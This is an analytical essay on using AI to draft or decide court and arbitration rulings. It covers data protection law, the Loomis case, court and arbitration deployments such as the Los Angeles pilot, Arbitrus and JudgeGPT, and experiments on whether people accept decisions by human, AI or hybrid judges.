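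UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals are also not binding. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that the guidelines, officially launched on 4 December 2025, set out 15 principles and emphasise human oversight and auditability. The law firm OlarteMoure writes in *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* that they aim to ensure that AI supports human judgment and does not replace it. The firm also cites a survey in which 44 percent of judicial staff already used AI tools but only 9 percent had received training. Many of these courts would have trouble finding the trained overseers the AI Act requires.

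The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties for judicial AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a court can introduce a drafting tool that does not meet Article 14 of the AI Act. The court must still comply with the GDPR and take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the amended rule does not require it to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

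### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The principle that a "token gesture" is not enough has moved from guidance into statute, but Parliament did not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could decide whether six minutes of human involvement is enough.

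Failing the test now has milder consequences. On 5 February 2026, a more permissive framework built on safeguards replaced a general prohibition with narrow exceptions, according to Emma Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation may now generally let software make significant decisions alone if it informs the people affected, lets them make representations, and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

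Sensitive data remain an exception. If the tenant writes that a wheelchair caused the scratches, a ruling that relies on this letter uses health data. Software may then decide alone only with the tenant's explicit consent or, broadly, where a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is a substantial public interest. A court could hardly know in advance which deposit claims will contain such a letter, so it would need a way to remove those claims from the automated queue.

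The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could have rejected the machine's result but never looked at it would be enough to keep the decision out of that category. Parliament evidently distinguished the opportunity to intervene from meaningful involvement, and it required meaningful involvement for ordinary decisions. That makes it difficult to argue that a British judge's unused power to reject a draft is enough.

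### Loomis and the explained sentence

American courts have addressed the question through the constitutional right to due process. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending by comparing their history with data on other offenders. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when he ruled out probation. He imposed two consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

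Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula and that the judge had sentenced him on group data instead of as an individual. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine the severity of a sentence or whether the offender goes to prison, and it may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Reports containing scores must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that some studies raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders, and that the program needs constant monitoring.

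The justices accepted that the score had not determined the sentence because the sentencing judge had named other, independent factors. He also said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Whether the sentence would have been the same is the right test, since a factor that changes nothing did not decide the case. But the judge applied that test to himself, and people may not know how much a number influenced them. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, pointed out that, other things being equal, a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

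In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that a judge using a tool like COMPAS must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. This was a reasonable safeguard in 2016, because COMPAS produced bar charts and the judge had to explain the decision in words. A language model can now write that explanation, listing independent factors and presenting its own proposed result as merely one consideration among several. The record would then look as *Loomis* requires without showing that the judge had done any reasoning.

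Another part of the judgment applies better to the tenant's case. The justices stressed that Loomis had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers that he could check for mistakes. If a court gave the tenant the machine's summary before the ruling, the tenant could point out the missing photograph. The judgment binds only Wisconsin's courts and concerns a score in a criminal case, so a court elsewhere would have to adopt this practice by choice.

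### Which arrangements would pass?

Sign-off would probably pass both the GDPR's test in the EU and the UK's own test if the judge opens the file and sometimes changes the draft, but it would fail both if judges approve drafts in batches. The invented court's six minutes fall between these cases, and neither law specifies how much checking is enough. An EU court might also apply SCHUFA to the draft itself, in which case even careful review before signing might not help.

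When software alone makes a decision, the GDPR requires the organisation to tell people so and to give them meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the judge's six minutes of review are enough to make the decision human, these two duties no longer apply, and the tenant may never learn that software wrote the ruling. The AI Act will narrow this gap from December 2027 by requiring courts to tell people when they use high-risk systems to help make decisions about them.

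Escalation easily passes the legal test for the 1,500 claims that a judge decides from the full file. The other 8,500 are solely automated, even if a judge wrote the sorting criteria, because no person takes part in the individual decision. An EU court would need legislation to authorise these automated decisions. Article 22 spells out the right to human intervention only for the contract and consent exceptions, but in SCHUFA the CJEU also held that national laws authorising automated decisions must provide it. An EU court using escalation would therefore also have to let the parties in the 8,500 automated claims ask for a human. This combination left 368 errors in the invented court.

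Audit sampling is not enough on its own in either place, because a tenant whose file is not in the sample has no way to reach a judge. Sampling may still be part of a lawful system. The CJEU also requires such national laws to make organisations minimise the risk of errors and correct inaccuracies, and a court would struggle to show it was doing this if it never re-decided any of its software's cases.

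EU and British law differ most when software makes the first ruling and a human judge hears any appeal. In the EU, the first ruling is a solely automated decision and needs legislation to authorise it, even though the parties can appeal to a judge. In the UK, data protection law would generally allow the ruling without a special exception, provided that the court tells the parties about the software and the claim involves no sensitive data. However, data protection law does not give software the power to decide cases, so a court would still need the change in the law that Vos insists on.

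It is also unsettled whether a decision remains "human-driven" if it can be appealed but nobody appeals. In the invented court, 9,564 of the 10,000 claims would end without a judge. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, but its text does not explicitly require the tribunal to consist of people.

It is also unclear how much the human must do once a party asks. The GDPR and the British Act require only "human intervention" and a chance to contest the decision, and a hurried official might claim to provide these by rereading the software's reasons. The EU regulators' guidelines call for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything the party adds, so an official following them would at least have to look at the photograph.

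## Which roles have humans kept in the first deployments, and which could they keep?

The law gives courts wide discretion over what a judge does with a machine's output, and the first courts and arbitration bodies to use language models have made different choices. Some let software draft rulings, others use it only for summaries and transcripts, and one private company offers arbitration with no human arbitrator.

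### An AI clerk in California and Michigan

Shlomo Klapper, a former law clerk at a federal appeals court, founded the American company Learned Hand in 2024 to give judges what he calls an AI clerk. The product combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters.

In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began piloting a tool with six civil judges and their research attorneys. It researches the law, summarises motions (the parties' requests for a ruling on some point) and helps to draft tentative rulings. These are provisional decisions that a Californian judge can release before a hearing, so that both sides know what they have to argue against. Some of the motions, such as those for summary judgment, can lead the judge to decide the whole dispute without a trial.

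Judges in the pilot must "review and edit the draft" before adopting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. They must therefore change the draft as well as sign off on it, though on a literal reading a trivial edit would be enough. The company tries to make the review easier by checking every sentence of a draft against the authorities it cites and linking to them. The links help a judge confirm what is in the draft, but they don't lead to anything it omits, such as the tenant's photograph.

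The parties may never be told that a judge used generative AI. Under state rules, judges should consider disclosing their use of it but don't have to. The court's own policy requires disclosure only if AI wrote the entire document, so a judge who fulfills the duty to edit never has to disclose.

Accounts differ on how far the pilot has gone. The Los Angeles Times reported in March that judges had started using the tool. In Wu's *Washington Post* article *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, one of them, Samantha Jessner, describes asking it for the controlling authorities on a point of law. A court spokesperson later told CalMatters that the tool is being tested on motions that judges have already decided, outside live cases, and that the court is months or even years from adopting such a tool. However, the contract permits use in live cases, and the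 court would not say whether plaintiffs know about the testing.

Old motions are a good place to start because the court can compare the software's draft with a ruling that a judge reached without it, as in an audit, and nobody loses a case if the draft is wrong. The court says it evaluates the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks, but it has not described the evaluation in detail. The company had published no results of its tests for accuracy and bias when CalMatters wrote about them in May 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the drafts are wrong or how often judges notice the errors.

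The contract, worth roughly $314,000 and running into early 2027, also includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. It would allow the court to use the tool on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets prisoners challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The court says it has not started any of these uses. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that colleagues might have trouble moving past the software's first analysis of a petition, a risk that editing the draft afterwards would not remove.

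Riverside County uses the same product more cautiously, under a $10,000 agreement. Seven civil and probate attorneys employed by the court use it mainly to draft research memos, and the court's chief executive says it does not draft tentative rulings. The attorney is best placed to catch a mistake, since the judge receives a memo the attorney has already worked on. If the attorney misses an omission, the judge may have even less reason to suspect one than if the memo had come directly from the software.

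The Michigan Supreme Court signed its contract in 2025 and uses the tool to help with applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases. Learned Hand (2025) announced that the court's staff would have access to the platform and that it was not meant to replace judges or staff. People still choose which appeals to hear, but the tool's task resembles the sorting stage of escalation. If a summary omits an applicant's best argument and the court refuses permission, the justices may never see that argument in full.

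### Arbitration with and without an arbitrator

Arbitration gives designers more freedom, because the parties choose by contract who decides their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers private arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone. According to the AAA, the software organises the submissions, summarises the claims for the parties to check and correct, then analyses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final award.

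This is also sign-off, but it differs from the Los Angeles pilot in two ways that matter to the parties. They know about the software because they have to opt in, and they can check the summary before anyone relies on it. A party is much more likely than a reviewer to notice a missing photograph. However, the parties in a documents-only case never speak to the arbitrator they have paid for and know that person only from the award.

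Arbitrus, a private American service, removes the human arbitrator as well. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, present it as a machine that automates all dispute resolution, from the parties' submissions to the written opinion. They chose private arbitration because they accept that nobody will let a machine run the federal courts, whereas American arbitration law lets parties agree on almost any method of appointing the decision-maker, which here is a program. They advertise a flat fee of $10,000, compared with a typical $100,000. That may appeal to companies with a large contract at stake, but it is several times the tenant's deposit.

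Gandall and McLaren, who run the company that makes Arbitrus, tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes, so the evaluation was not independent. They report that the software invented no sources and left no answers incomplete, but cited two sources that did not support its point. Even with no fabrications in 100 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent, which would mean 300 affected rulings in a court with 10,000 claims. An opinion can also cite only real, relevant cases and still award the money to the wrong side. The test therefore offers little support for their paper's claim that Arbitrus already performs as well as human arbitrators.

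A judge may still become involved if the losing party refuses to pay, because the winner must then ask a court to enforce the award. American courts can set awards aside only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, evident partiality or an arbitrator exceeding the powers granted by the contract. They cannot do so for an ordinary mistake about the facts, so enforcement does not replace an appeal in which a human decides the case afresh.

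### Measured results from Pakistan

Pakistan has published much better evidence about its own tool, JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and laws and answers judges' questions with citations. Dawn's *Study finds AI use in trial courts results in over 6pc more* reports that Sultan Mehmood, Christoph Goessmann and Elliott Ash ran a randomised trial with 1,559 judges in 118 courts, roughly half of the country's trial judges. One group received the chatbot and training in using it for judicial work, a second received the chatbot and a general seminar on law and technology, and a third received only the seminar.

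The training made a large difference, and access to the tool alone had little effect. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes the training as six 90-minute lectures on which tasks suit the tool, where it falls short and how to check its answers. After 40 weeks, the trained judges had sent the tool more than 200 prompts each on average, compared with fewer than 50 for the untrained judges. Districts with a moderate share of trained judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent.

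The researchers also looked for a loss of quality and found none. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly. A language model compared pairs of judgments, and two Pakistani lawyers validated its ratings. It rated the trained judges' rulings better in 59 percent of comparisons, against 42 percent for the control group. These results are encouraging about how well the rulings read and how often people contested them, but they are weaker evidence that the rulings were correct. A well-written ruling can rest on a mistaken view of the facts, and most people who suffer an error may never appeal, as in the invented court.

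Judges keep a larger role with JudgeGPT than when the Los Angeles tool drafts a tentative ruling, because they start the exchange, ask for something specific and decide what to do with the answer. Dawn reports that the training encouraged judges to use JudgeGPT to improve and summarise text rather than to answer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify. Even so, about 60 percent of all queries were about laws, procedures or legal concepts.

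### Courts that confine AI to assistance

Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, AI in England and Wales is to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case", and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, as Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports. The statement is more restrictive than Vos, who has speculated about machine decisions made with the parties' consent. Sir Colin Birss, who issued it as lead judge for AI, is due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls.

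The English pilots have covered transcription, redaction, plain-language versions of documents, chronologies, summaries and document analysis, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*, an article on the statement. They have also examined how reliable the outputs are and how much human checking they need. Judges may use only approved tools, with data kept in the UK and web access switched off. HMCTS (2026), the agency that runs the courts, plans similar uses and promises that AI will not replace judicial decisions.

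A duty to verify every output can cancel the benefit of a summary. A judge can verify a transcript by listening to a doubtful passage, but verifying that a summary of forty documents omits nothing important requires reading all forty. Birss used ChatGPT for a paragraph of a judgment in 2023, and explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. A judge who has not read the file is much less able to recognise an acceptable summary of it.

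Separate guidance for English judges accepts AI for summaries and administrative tasks but warns against using it for legal research or analysis, as the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* explains. Judges in Los Angeles and Pakistan routinely use it for research. English judges also don't have to tell the parties much. The first version of the guidance, from December 2023, noted that judges are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

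Quebec's courts are stricter still. They adopted joint guidelines in 2026 after a newspaper found references to non-existent cases in a judge's decision. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do administrative work and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, reason about the law, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. A Los Angeles judge working on a machine-drafted tentative ruling would break several of these rules.

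In June 2026, India's Supreme Court released draft regulations for all the country's courts and tribunals. Under the draft, no court may reach a judicial outcome "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone", and every adjudicatory function needs a human in the loop, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). Permitted tasks include research, translation, transcription and summaries, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. The draft would bar AI from deciding cases or bail, imposing sentences, assessing credibility, predicting outcomes or giving accused people risk scores. The ban on risk scores would rule out the kind of report that the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed in *Loomis*.

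The Indian draft is also unusually open with the parties. Financial Express' *Supreme Court's AI framework explained* reports that courts would have to tell parties if AI significantly influenced the handling of their case in a way that could affect the proceedings, and that judges could not blame the software for a wrong decision. The rules were not yet in force in mid-July, when Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* (2026) described the court as still drafting them. The draft's word "alone" has the same weakness as "solely" in the GDPR, since a judge who approves a result after a glance could claim to satisfy it.

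China has had a comparable rule since December 2022, when its Supreme People's Court issued opinions on judicial AI. The opinions bar AI from deciding cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and allow judges to treat its output only as a reference. The judge remains responsible for the decision. Users may also decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time, though litigants can hardly exercise that right if the judge uses the tool without telling them.

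Estonia does not belong among the deployments, although it is often listed as the country with a robot judge. Its Ministry of Justice has denied that any such project existed, and its semi-automated payment orders are very different from deciding whether to believe a tenant or a landlord.

### Eight roles a person could keep

We can compare the deployments and policies by who does each job that a court might reserve for people in the early years of automation.

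| Role | Where a person has it | Where no person clearly has it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the parties | Los Angeles, if the judge holds a hearing on the tentative ruling | AAA, since the cases are documents-only; Arbitrus |
| Judging credibility | Quebec; India's draft; England and Wales | Arbitrus |
| Exercising discretion | All the courts; the AAA's arbitrator when reviewing | Arbitrus |
| Reviewing drafts | Los Angeles; AAA; England and Wales | Arbitrus |
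| Taking escalated cases | Nowhere as a separate role, because a person is supposed to decide every case | Arbitrus |
| Explaining the result | Quebec, where judges must write the reasons | Los Angeles and the AAA, where software can draft them; Arbitrus |
| Auditing | Pakistan, by researchers; Los Angeles, by quarterly evaluation; England and Wales, in pilots | Arbitrus, apart from its makers' test |
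| Suspending the system | England and Wales, through a steering group of which the lead AI judge is chair | Arbitrus, apart from the company itself |

A court could keep the first role, hearing the parties, even if it automated most of the others. A judge might spend fifteen minutes on a call with the tenant and the landlord, and leave the paperwork and the first draft to software. This would preserve the participation that Fuller thought essential to adjudication, but only if the judge can act on what the parties say.

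Judging credibility is harder to reserve for humans than the rules suggest. India's draft bars AI from assessing whether a witness or litigant is believable but lets it summarise documents. In a deposit claim, a summary might report that the landlord "documented" the scratches and that the tenant "claims" they were old. That wording gives the judge a reason to doubt the tenant, even though the software has not formally assessed anyone's credibility. To keep this role human, a court would need to have the judge read both parties' original letters, which may take five minutes in such a case.

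How much discretion judges keep may depend more on when they use AI than on how the policy is worded. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told the *Washington Post* that in areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case. In Los Angeles, the tool can produce a tentative ruling for the judge to edit when the judge may not yet have a firm view. Deciding first leaves Rodriguez to judge questions such as how scratched a fifteen-year-old floor may be, but it saves less time because he has to work out the answer himself. A court could require this practice by having judges record a result before the system shows them a draft.

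Such habits already affect many cases, regardless of what the official pilots involve. Wu reports that, of 112 federal judges who answered a survey, more than 60 percent had used at least one of a set of popular AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22 percent used AI daily or weekly. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Still, how judges and AI divide the work in many American courtrooms probably depends on what the individual judge finds sensible.

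The row for escalated cases is empty because the courts' official position is that a judge decides every case, which leaves the software nothing to pass on. The English position statement provides a "route for escalation", but it is for concerns about a tool, not for individual claims. None of the policies described above specifies who would write the criteria if a court let software decide routine claims.

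Explaining a result involves more than signing the reasons. The tenant may ask why the landlord keeps 600 euros and not 300. A judge who worked out the sum can answer, and can notice while answering that the reasoning is weak, whereas a judge who approved the draft would have to look up what the software wrote. India's rule against blaming the software is useful because it makes the judge answerable for a mistake, but a judge can be answerable for a decision without being able to explain it. Quebec's ban on machine-drafted reasons deals with the problem more directly, but it rules out using language models for the task in which they save the most typing.

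People other than the judges who use the tool can audit it. Pakistan's trial is persuasive partly because researchers compared randomly chosen groups instead of just asking judges whether the chatbot had helped. Los Angeles could come close to this cheaply by publishing how often the software's drafts agreed with judges' earlier rulings on the same motions, and what went wrong when they didn't.

To be able to suspend a system, a court needs spare judges as well as authority. In England and Wales the steering group assesses every new product or use before it can proceed, and it is the sole route for oversight of these tools, so the authority exists. But suppose the invented court adopts sign-off and keeps only enough judges for the 1,000 hours of review it needs each year. If the software develops a serious fault, deciding the 10,000 claims by hand will take 10,000 hours, and the court will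 not have enough judges to do it. To keep this role, a court has to either keep paying for judges it does not need on an ordinary day or accept a long queue when something breaks.

### Dividing the tasks instead of sharing them

Several of these roles become doubtful because, when software drafts a decision and a judge edits it, nobody can tell afterwards which of them exercised the discretion or supplied the reasons. A recent proposal in legal scholarship is to avoid this by dividing the work of deciding a case into smaller tasks and giving each one entirely to the software or entirely to the judge.

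The proposal rests on the claim, surprising to many people, that a machine with a human supervisor can be less safe than a machine alone. If the supervisor tends to go along with the output, the machine is in effect deciding, but under weaker safeguards. A court that openly let software decide deposit claims would need a law permitting it and would presumably demand strong evidence that the software works. A court that lets the same software "assist" a judge may ask for much less, because it counts on the judge to catch the mistakes. The result can be an inadequately tested machine supervised by an inattentive judge. The argument is only as strong as the evidence that judges are in fact this inattentive.

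The tasks can be roughly ranked by how much they require a judge's skills. Answering questions about opening hours, filling in templates, anonymising published judgments, transcribing hearings and retrieving documents never needed those skills. Under the proposal, software would take over these tasks once the court had checked that it does them properly. Summaries come next, because choosing what to include means deciding what is relevant. They are followed by tools that supposedly detect lies or find similar cases, tools that answer questions about the case in hand, and finally tools that draft the ruling. For all of these, the court or the legislature should choose deliberately between the judge and the machine. If it would not trust the machine to do a task alone, it should keep AI out of that task altogether.

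In the deposit dispute, software would check the form, queue the claim and transcribe the hearing. The judge would read the letters, look at the photographs, decide the sum and write the reasons without a summary or draft, so the photograph missing from the summary would no longer be a problem. But most of the time savings would be lost too. If clerical work takes ten minutes of the hour a judge spends on each claim, the invented court's 10,000 hours would fall to about 8,300, compared with 1,000 under sign-off. In a country like Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents according to The Decoder, a court might reasonably think this saves too little time.

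The tasks are also harder to separate than the proposal requires. Transcription counts as clerical, but software that drops the "not" from "the floor was not scratched" has changed the evidence. The parties can catch that mistake if they see the transcript during the hearing, so even a fully delegated task may need someone to check it. Similarly, a search tool that fails to find a document leaves it out as effectively as a summary that omits it.

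Another remedy is to let humans and machines share tasks but require institutions to justify the arrangement. Before adopting a tool for important decisions, a court would publish its case for the tool, including evidence that the planned human review works. Los Angeles, for example, would have to show that its judges find the errors in machine-drafted rulings, not just that it has told them to edit. Supporters of a clean division between human and machine tasks worry that courts would write strained justifications for tools they had already decided to buy. That could happen, but outsiders could at least test a published justification.

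Among the courts, Quebec comes closest to the clear division of roles that the proposal calls for. In the English pilots, redaction falls on one side of that division and summaries on the other, while the drafting of tentative rulings in Los Angeles is the kind of mixture the proposal is meant to end. Arbitrus, awkwardly for the proposal, meets the demand for a clear division very well, because the machine openly does everything. With a clear division, the parties know who decides their case, but whether software should decide it needs a separate argument.

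Schwartz's plan for discovery disputes suggests that a court could also divide the work between software and judge by issue instead of by type of task. In the deposit case, the landlord and the tenant might both accept the software's proposal of 150 euros for cleaning, and the judge could spend the whole hour on the dispute about the floor.

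## Do people accept a court decision more readily when a human takes part?

The courts' promise that a judge remains responsible could matter to the tenant and the landlord even if the judge changes nothing, because they may prefer a ruling that a person answers for. Researchers have studied this preference mainly with vignettes, which are short invented cases that participants read before answering questions. Each participant is usually assigned one version of a case at random. If the versions differ only in who decides, a difference between the average answers comes from either that change or chance.

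Many of the experiments compare a human judge with a machine that decides alone. They show how much public acceptance a court might lose through full automation, but not how much it would regain if a judge signed the machine's decisions. Measuring that requires experiments in which a judge and a machine work together, and there are far fewer of those.

### John Smith's three cases

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments in the United States. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, using quotas to match the population by age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read about one of three cases in which John Smith, aged 25, lost. In the first, he lost an arbitration over a refund for a $2,500 camera with a supposed smudge on the lens. In the second, he had to stay in jail before his trial on a marijuana charge. In the third, he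 robbed a bank, frightened a teller into a fatal heart attack and received the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the vignettes described both in matching terms. In the bail case, both could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether John would flee or commit another offence. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair. Their ratings averaged 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided. Chen and colleagues call this the human-AI fairness gap. The averages below follow from their published regression.

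| Case | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The camera dispute is the most similar of the three cases to the deposit claim, since both depend on the condition of an object. It has the smallest gap, and the prison sentence has the largest. However, the differences between the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap is consistent across the three cases. That conclusion is a little too strong, because given the margin of error, the gap for the prison sentence could be about 0.65 points wider than the gap for the camera dispute, or 0.25 points narrower. A court can't infer from these figures that people would object to an algorithm no more in a prison sentence than in a deposit claim.

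The kind of case affected the ratings much more than whether the judge was a human or an algorithm. A human who refused a refund scored lower than an algorithm that imposed the maximum prison sentence. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration itself, though the cases differ in many other ways. If they are right, putting a human arbitrator at the end of a private procedure may not make it look as fair as a public court.

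A repeat of the experiment in March 2021 used only the bail case, with 5,086 new participants. The gap was a modest 0.58 points, with averages of about 4.8 for the human judge and 4.2 for the algorithm. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the human judge would give the higher rating about 59 times in 100, counting ties as half. Even the algorithm's average was slightly above the midpoint of the scale, although John stayed in jail.

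### What a hearing and a flowchart add

Chen and colleagues also varied whether John had a hearing, where he could explain his side in person. In hearings before an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for it, and the vignette described the algorithm as able to evaluate his credibility and emotions.

They separately varied whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. An interpretable decision used a flowchart, so John could see how much each factor mattered and how a different fact would have changed the result. An uninterpretable decision was just as rigorous, but too complex to describe in simple terms.

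In the larger experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and interpretability raised it by 0.30. Each improved the ratings of both the algorithm and the human judge, so participants evidently didn't find it pointless to plead with a computer.

Participants gave about the same fairness ratings to an algorithm that held a hearing and issued an interpretable decision as to a human judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", because the two improvements together roughly make up for the gap in perceived fairness between algorithms and human judges. A court might be able to afford them, because a machine can hold 10,000 hearings a year more cheaply than judges can.

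The comparison depends on whether the human judge also holds a hearing, though. The gap is 0.52 points when neither the judge nor the algorithm holds one and 0.65 when both do. The increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gap shrinks. Offsetting therefore works for a court whose judges now decide on paper and couldn't spare the time for hearings, but it wouldn't help much where tenants already get fifteen minutes with a judge.

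The finding on interpretability also applies more narrowly than it first appears. The flowchart let people trace how the result came about, which is different from giving them reasons. A language model can write the tenant two fluent pages on why the landlord keeps 600 euros, but nobody can reliably work out from them what the model would have decided if the floor had been newer. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether such written reasons would make the decision seem fairer.

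About one participant in five also misremembered whether John had a hearing. Their answers probably reduce the measured effect of a hearing, which may be somewhat larger among people who notice whether there was one.

### Which beliefs account for the gap

The gap may exist because people want to be heard and understood, and doubt that a machine can do either. To test this, Chen and colleagues also asked participants whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, how often it would decide correctly (from 0 to 100 percent), and whether John felt that he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments.

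The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in fairness ratings each belief explained. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap, participants who thought the judge and the algorithm equally accurate would rate the two procedures as equally fair. The gap would arise only because people, on average, expect more mistakes from the algorithm.

In the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. Beliefs about whether John's perspective was understood accounted for 12 percent, and beliefs about his opportunity to speak for only 2 percent. Together, the four beliefs leave roughly 30 percent of the gap unexplained.

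If this is right, a court could narrow the gap by showing that its software is accurate, perhaps by publishing audit results. A tenant who learned that judges had re-decided 500 rulings and found few errors might mind less that no judge had read the ruling in their own case. A worse result, such as the invented court's 8 percent error rate, might instead persuade the tenant to ask for a judge.

The analysis is much weaker than the experiment it is based on. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned who decided the case, but they couldn't randomly assign people's beliefs about accuracy. They adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but had to assume that nothing else influenced both those beliefs and the fairness ratings. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and impossible to verify.

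The order of the questions is another reason for caution. Participants rated fairness before answering the other four questions, so someone who had just called the algorithm unfair might have lowered their rating of its accuracy to match. The question about speaking, unlike the others, asked participants to guess how John felt, which may partly explain the low figure of 2 percent.

*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,822 people in total. According to *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025), participants imagined going to a local court to divorce their partner, and said how much they would trust the judge and whether they would file the case. They trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one, and were more willing to file in a court where a human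 would decide. They trusted the algorithm less when the partner had mental health problems than in other cases.

Willingness to file is closer to acceptance than a fairness rating is, because it concerns whether people would use the court at all. The effect of the partner's illness suggests that people care more about a judge's understanding when a case calls for sympathy. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Chen and colleagues' figure of 12 percent. Their bail case depended on predicting whether John would flee or reoffend, and they chose it partly because it required little moral judgment.

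It is unclear whether the understanding has to come from a person. Watamura and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment with clips of a trial, participants trusted a robot judge that showed empathy towards the defendant as much as they trusted a human judge, and they accepted its sentence to the same extent.

### A judge and a machine together

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, made the comparison most relevant to courts that use sign-off. In an online experiment, 264 participants rated the fairness of a legal decision described as coming from a human judge, an AI judge, or a human and an AI together. They rated the AI judge's decisions significantly less fair than the human judge's, both in procedure and in how the judge treated people. They rated the joint decisions much like the human judge's.

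Demir and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence that adding a human to an automated decision restores its apparent fairness, but it was small. If they divided the participants evenly, each group had 88 people. An experiment of that size has about a 40% chance of missing a difference as large as the one Chen and colleagues found. People may therefore see a mixed decision as somewhat less fair than a human one, even though this experiment did not detect a difference.

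Participants also knew only what they were told about the decision's source, so the experiment tested how they responded to the appearance of human involvement rather than its actual extent. We can't tell from it whether people would still approve if they knew that the judge had signed the machine's draft after reviewing it for only thirty seconds.

The legal scholar Ric Simmons studied judges who use algorithms as aids. According to Chen and colleagues, he found that people are sceptical of judges who rely on predictive algorithms. This fits with Demir and colleagues' result if people accept mixed decisions more readily than fully automated ones but less readily than fully human ones. The same mixed decision may relieve a litigant who expected only software and disappoint one who expected a judge.

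In *Would People Reject AI Judgments as Being Procedurally Unfair?*, Bentsen and Johannesson describe a larger experiment that may settle the question, using a broad and representative sample of Norwegians. Participants read about AI that either supports human judges or decides independently, and the researchers also vary whether the system can be explained. Their conference abstract doesn't report results.

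People may also care which part of the work the machine does. An online survey of 269 people in Lithuania in May and June 2021 divided a judge's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying the decision out, for instance by writing it up. For each stage, respondents picked the level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, that they thought would best ensure a fair verdict.

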